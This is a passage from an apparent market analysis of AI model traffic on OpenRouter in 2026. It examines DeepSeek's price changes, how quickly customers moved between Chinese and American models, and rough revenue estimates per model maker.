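Nemotron then fell to tenth place, although its traffic rose to 4.3 trillion tokens. The National Business Daily, which counts nine models, reported that American traffic had fallen by 27%, while 刘, who counted ten, reported a fall of 5%.

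Chinese traffic recovered immediately. V4.1-Flash-1017 gained 35 trillion tokens in the last week of November, and Hy4 flash gained 16.4 trillion. Hy4 flash's rise from 10.2 to 26.6 trillion is an increase of 161%, although both reports give it as 47%.

### DeepSeek's price increase as a test

DeepSeek raised its prices on 16 August. If customers had chosen V4 Flash only because it was so cheap, many should have left.

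| Price per million tokens | Cached input | New input | Output | Agent session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Flash, until 16 August | $0.0028 | $0.14 | $0.28 | $0.22 |
| V4 Flash, off-peak | $0.007 | $0.22 | $0.66 | $0.41 |
| V4 Flash, peak | $0.014 | $0.44 | $1.32 | $0.82 |
| V4.1 Flash, off-peak, from 10 September | $0.003 | $0.15 | $0.60 | $0.29 |
| V4.1 Flash, peak, from 10 September | $0.006 | $0.30 | $1.20 | $0.59 |

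The last column shows the cost of the agent session used earlier, with 90% of the input cached. The V4 Flash prices come from DeepSeek and from Dünya's *DeepSeek’ten yapay zekâya 4 kat zam* (2026), and the V4.1 Flash prices come from Yotta Labs' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026).

The press mostly reported the peak prices, for example in *DeepSeek's AI models are about to cost four times more* (Moon, 2026). Peak hours are 01:00 to 04:00 and 06:00 to 10:00 UTC on weekdays, which is evening and night in the United States. An American customer working in the daytime therefore always paid the off-peak price, and the session cost a little less than twice as much as before.

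V4 Flash was also no longer clearly the cheapest choice. OpenAI had cut GPT-5.6 Luna's price at the end of July to $0.20 for input and $1.20 for output, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek to Raise Prices as OpenAI Offers Latest Cut Amid Industry Shift*. With OpenAI's usual discount for cached input, the session would cost $0.61 on Luna, less than on V4 Flash at peak times.

| Week (2026) | DeepSeek's Flash models (trillion tokens) | Share of all traffic |
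|---|---|---|
| 3–9 August | 14.7 | 21% |
| 31 August–6 September | 17.6 | 15% |
| 5–11 October | at least 41 | at least 24% |
| 2–8 November | 73.6 | 35% |
| 23–29 November | 113.5 | 45% |

V4 Flash's traffic grew by 20% between the first two weeks in the table, so the price increase did not drive customers away on balance. But total traffic grew by 67%, so its share fell by six percentage points. Free competitors must account for some of that loss. The stealth model Ox Alpha, which Zhipu AI later identified as its GLM-5.3-Flash, reached 15.7 trillion tokens in the last full week of August, according to the National Business Daily. MiniMax also made its M3 model free on OpenRouter from 24 August to 6 September.

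Two other things weaken the test. First, DeepSeek had released a much better version of V4 Flash at the end of July. It solved 82.7% of problems on a benchmark of command-line tasks, compared with 61.8% for the earlier version, according to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*. Customers were still moving to the new version in August, which may have hidden losses caused by the price. Second, customers could switch to a cheaper host without reducing DeepSeek's token count.

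V4.1 Flash, released on 10 September, changed both quality and price. The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model* cites an estimate that the new prices were up to 32% lower. The model reached 41 trillion tokens a week within a month, although the session still cost a third more than in July.

DeepSeek's 17 October update, V4.1-Flash-1017, is the best test because it improved the model without changing the price. Its weekly traffic tripled in five weeks, from 33.6 to 100 trillion tokens, while total traffic grew by a third. Hy4 flash had lower list prices and about a quarter as much traffic, though it had been out for only two weeks.

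So price alone doesn't explain DeepSeek's traffic, but it clearly mattered. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* found that daily use of Luna rose 13.8-fold while OpenAI was discounting it, but use of the full-price GPT-5.6 Sol rose only 1.1-fold. Most of the share OpenAI gained came from other companies.

DeepSeek's models also stayed very cheap. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ pazarında Çin rüzgarı sürüyor* puts the effective price of V4.1-Flash-1017 in late November at about $0.0094 per million input tokens, after caching and competition among more than 40 hosts. That is about half of V4 Flash's effective price in May. Nobody has yet tested what customers would do if DeepSeek charged as much as Anthropic.

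### Which of May's leaders remained

None of the nine models on the chart in late November had existed in May. Several of their makers had been leaders then.

| Model maker | Leading model in May | Later models on the chart | 23–29 November (trillion tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4 Flash | V4.1 Flash, V4.1-Flash-1017 | 113.5 |
| Tencent | Hy3 preview | Hy3, Hy4 preview, Hy4, Hy4 flash | 26.6 |
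| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 6.6 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | about 4.5 |
| Xiaomi | MiMo-V2.5-Pro | MiMo-V2.5, MiMo-V2.6-Flash | not on the chart |

DeepSeek did not hold first place continuously. Ox Alpha, Hy4 preview and GPT-5.6 Luna each led for a week between 24 August and 13 September. V4.1 Flash then took the lead, and a DeepSeek model has been first every week since 5 October.

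Traffic to Tencent's models moved to each new version almost immediately. Hy4 preview ranked fifth in the last week of October and had dropped out of the ranking a week later, when Hy4 entered with 12.8 trillion tokens, according to 宋 (2026), in *210万亿Token！全球AI大模型周调用量榜单出炉*. Hy4 flash replaced Hy4 after two weeks. These quick switches are further evidence that one or a few large customers account for much of Tencent's traffic, unless a free offer or an automatic redirect caused them.

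The other two Chinese makers in the table did less well. Kimi K2.6 left the chart in the week of 18 May, and Moonshot's next strong showing was with K3.1 Pro in November. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 was third with 9.1 trillion tokens in late August, dropped off the chart the next week and was fifth the week after. Its successor, MiMo-V2.6-Flash, had 11.5 trillion tokens in early October, when Global Times listed it third, but only 4.2 trillion in mid-November.

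MiniMax's M3.1 Flash was just as unsteady. 刘 took its 461% growth in mid-November as a sign that developers were adopting more new Chinese models, but it had ranked third in October and had since lost most of its traffic. Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash was the exception, processing between 11.9 and 13.2 trillion tokens in every week with a published figure from September to November, while OpenRouter's total traffic doubled.

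Customers therefore seem to have had almost no loyalty to particular models, but some loyalty to makers that kept releasing better or cheaper ones. The totals can't confirm this for individual customers, since a maker's total could stay the same even if new users replaced half of its old ones.

### What the Chinese companies earned

No Chinese company seems to publish its revenue from OpenRouter, but spending on the most-used model, V4.1-Flash-1017, can be roughly estimated. If 98% of its 100 trillion tokens in the last week of November were input, customers paid about $2.2 million that week, $0.9 million for input and $1.3 million for output. If output made up 4% of tokens instead of 2%, the total would be $3.5 million. DeepSeek shared this money with more than 40 other hosts.

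Claude Opus 5.5 processed 6.6 trillion tokens that week, at list prices of $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. If the proportions of input and caching were the same as in the agent session, customers would have paid about $7.5 million, over three times as much as for a model with 15 times the traffic.

American models also led in spending on OpenRouter. Coding accounted for 16.2% of all spending on the service, and Claude Opus 5.5 received 22% of that money in mid-November, according to 刘. Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 10.1%, and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017 came sixth with 5.2%. Kimi K3.1 Pro thus earned about twice as much from coding as the DeepSeek model, with about a sixteenth of the DeepSeek model's overall traffic, so a Chinese company can earn more with an expensive model than with a popular one. Across all tasks, daily spending on Google's models passed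 spending on Anthropic's in late November for the first time that year, according to GIGAZINE's *「Gemini 4 Neon」が好調なGoogleがAIモデルへの支出額でAnthropicを抜きOpenRouterで首位に* (2026).

Low revenue doesn't necessarily mean losses. A UBS survey cited by Yicai Global found gross margins of mostly 20 to 40% among Chinese model developers and concluded that they were not paying to boost adoption. But gross margins exclude the cost of developing new models. The free offers from MiniMax and Zhipu that summer were also at least a form of promotion.

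DeepSeek depends much more on investors than on OpenRouter traffic. OhmyNews' *중국 AI기업들, 미국 GPU로부터 독립하는 4가지 방식* reports that it raised about 150 billion yuan (roughly $22 billion) in 2026, mostly for data centres and chips. At $2.2 million a week, all customer spending on its leading model through OpenRouter would total about $115 million a year. Even so, when DeepSeek ran short of computing capacity, it gave paying API customers priority and, from 16 November, limited free users' daily use and the length of their conversations.
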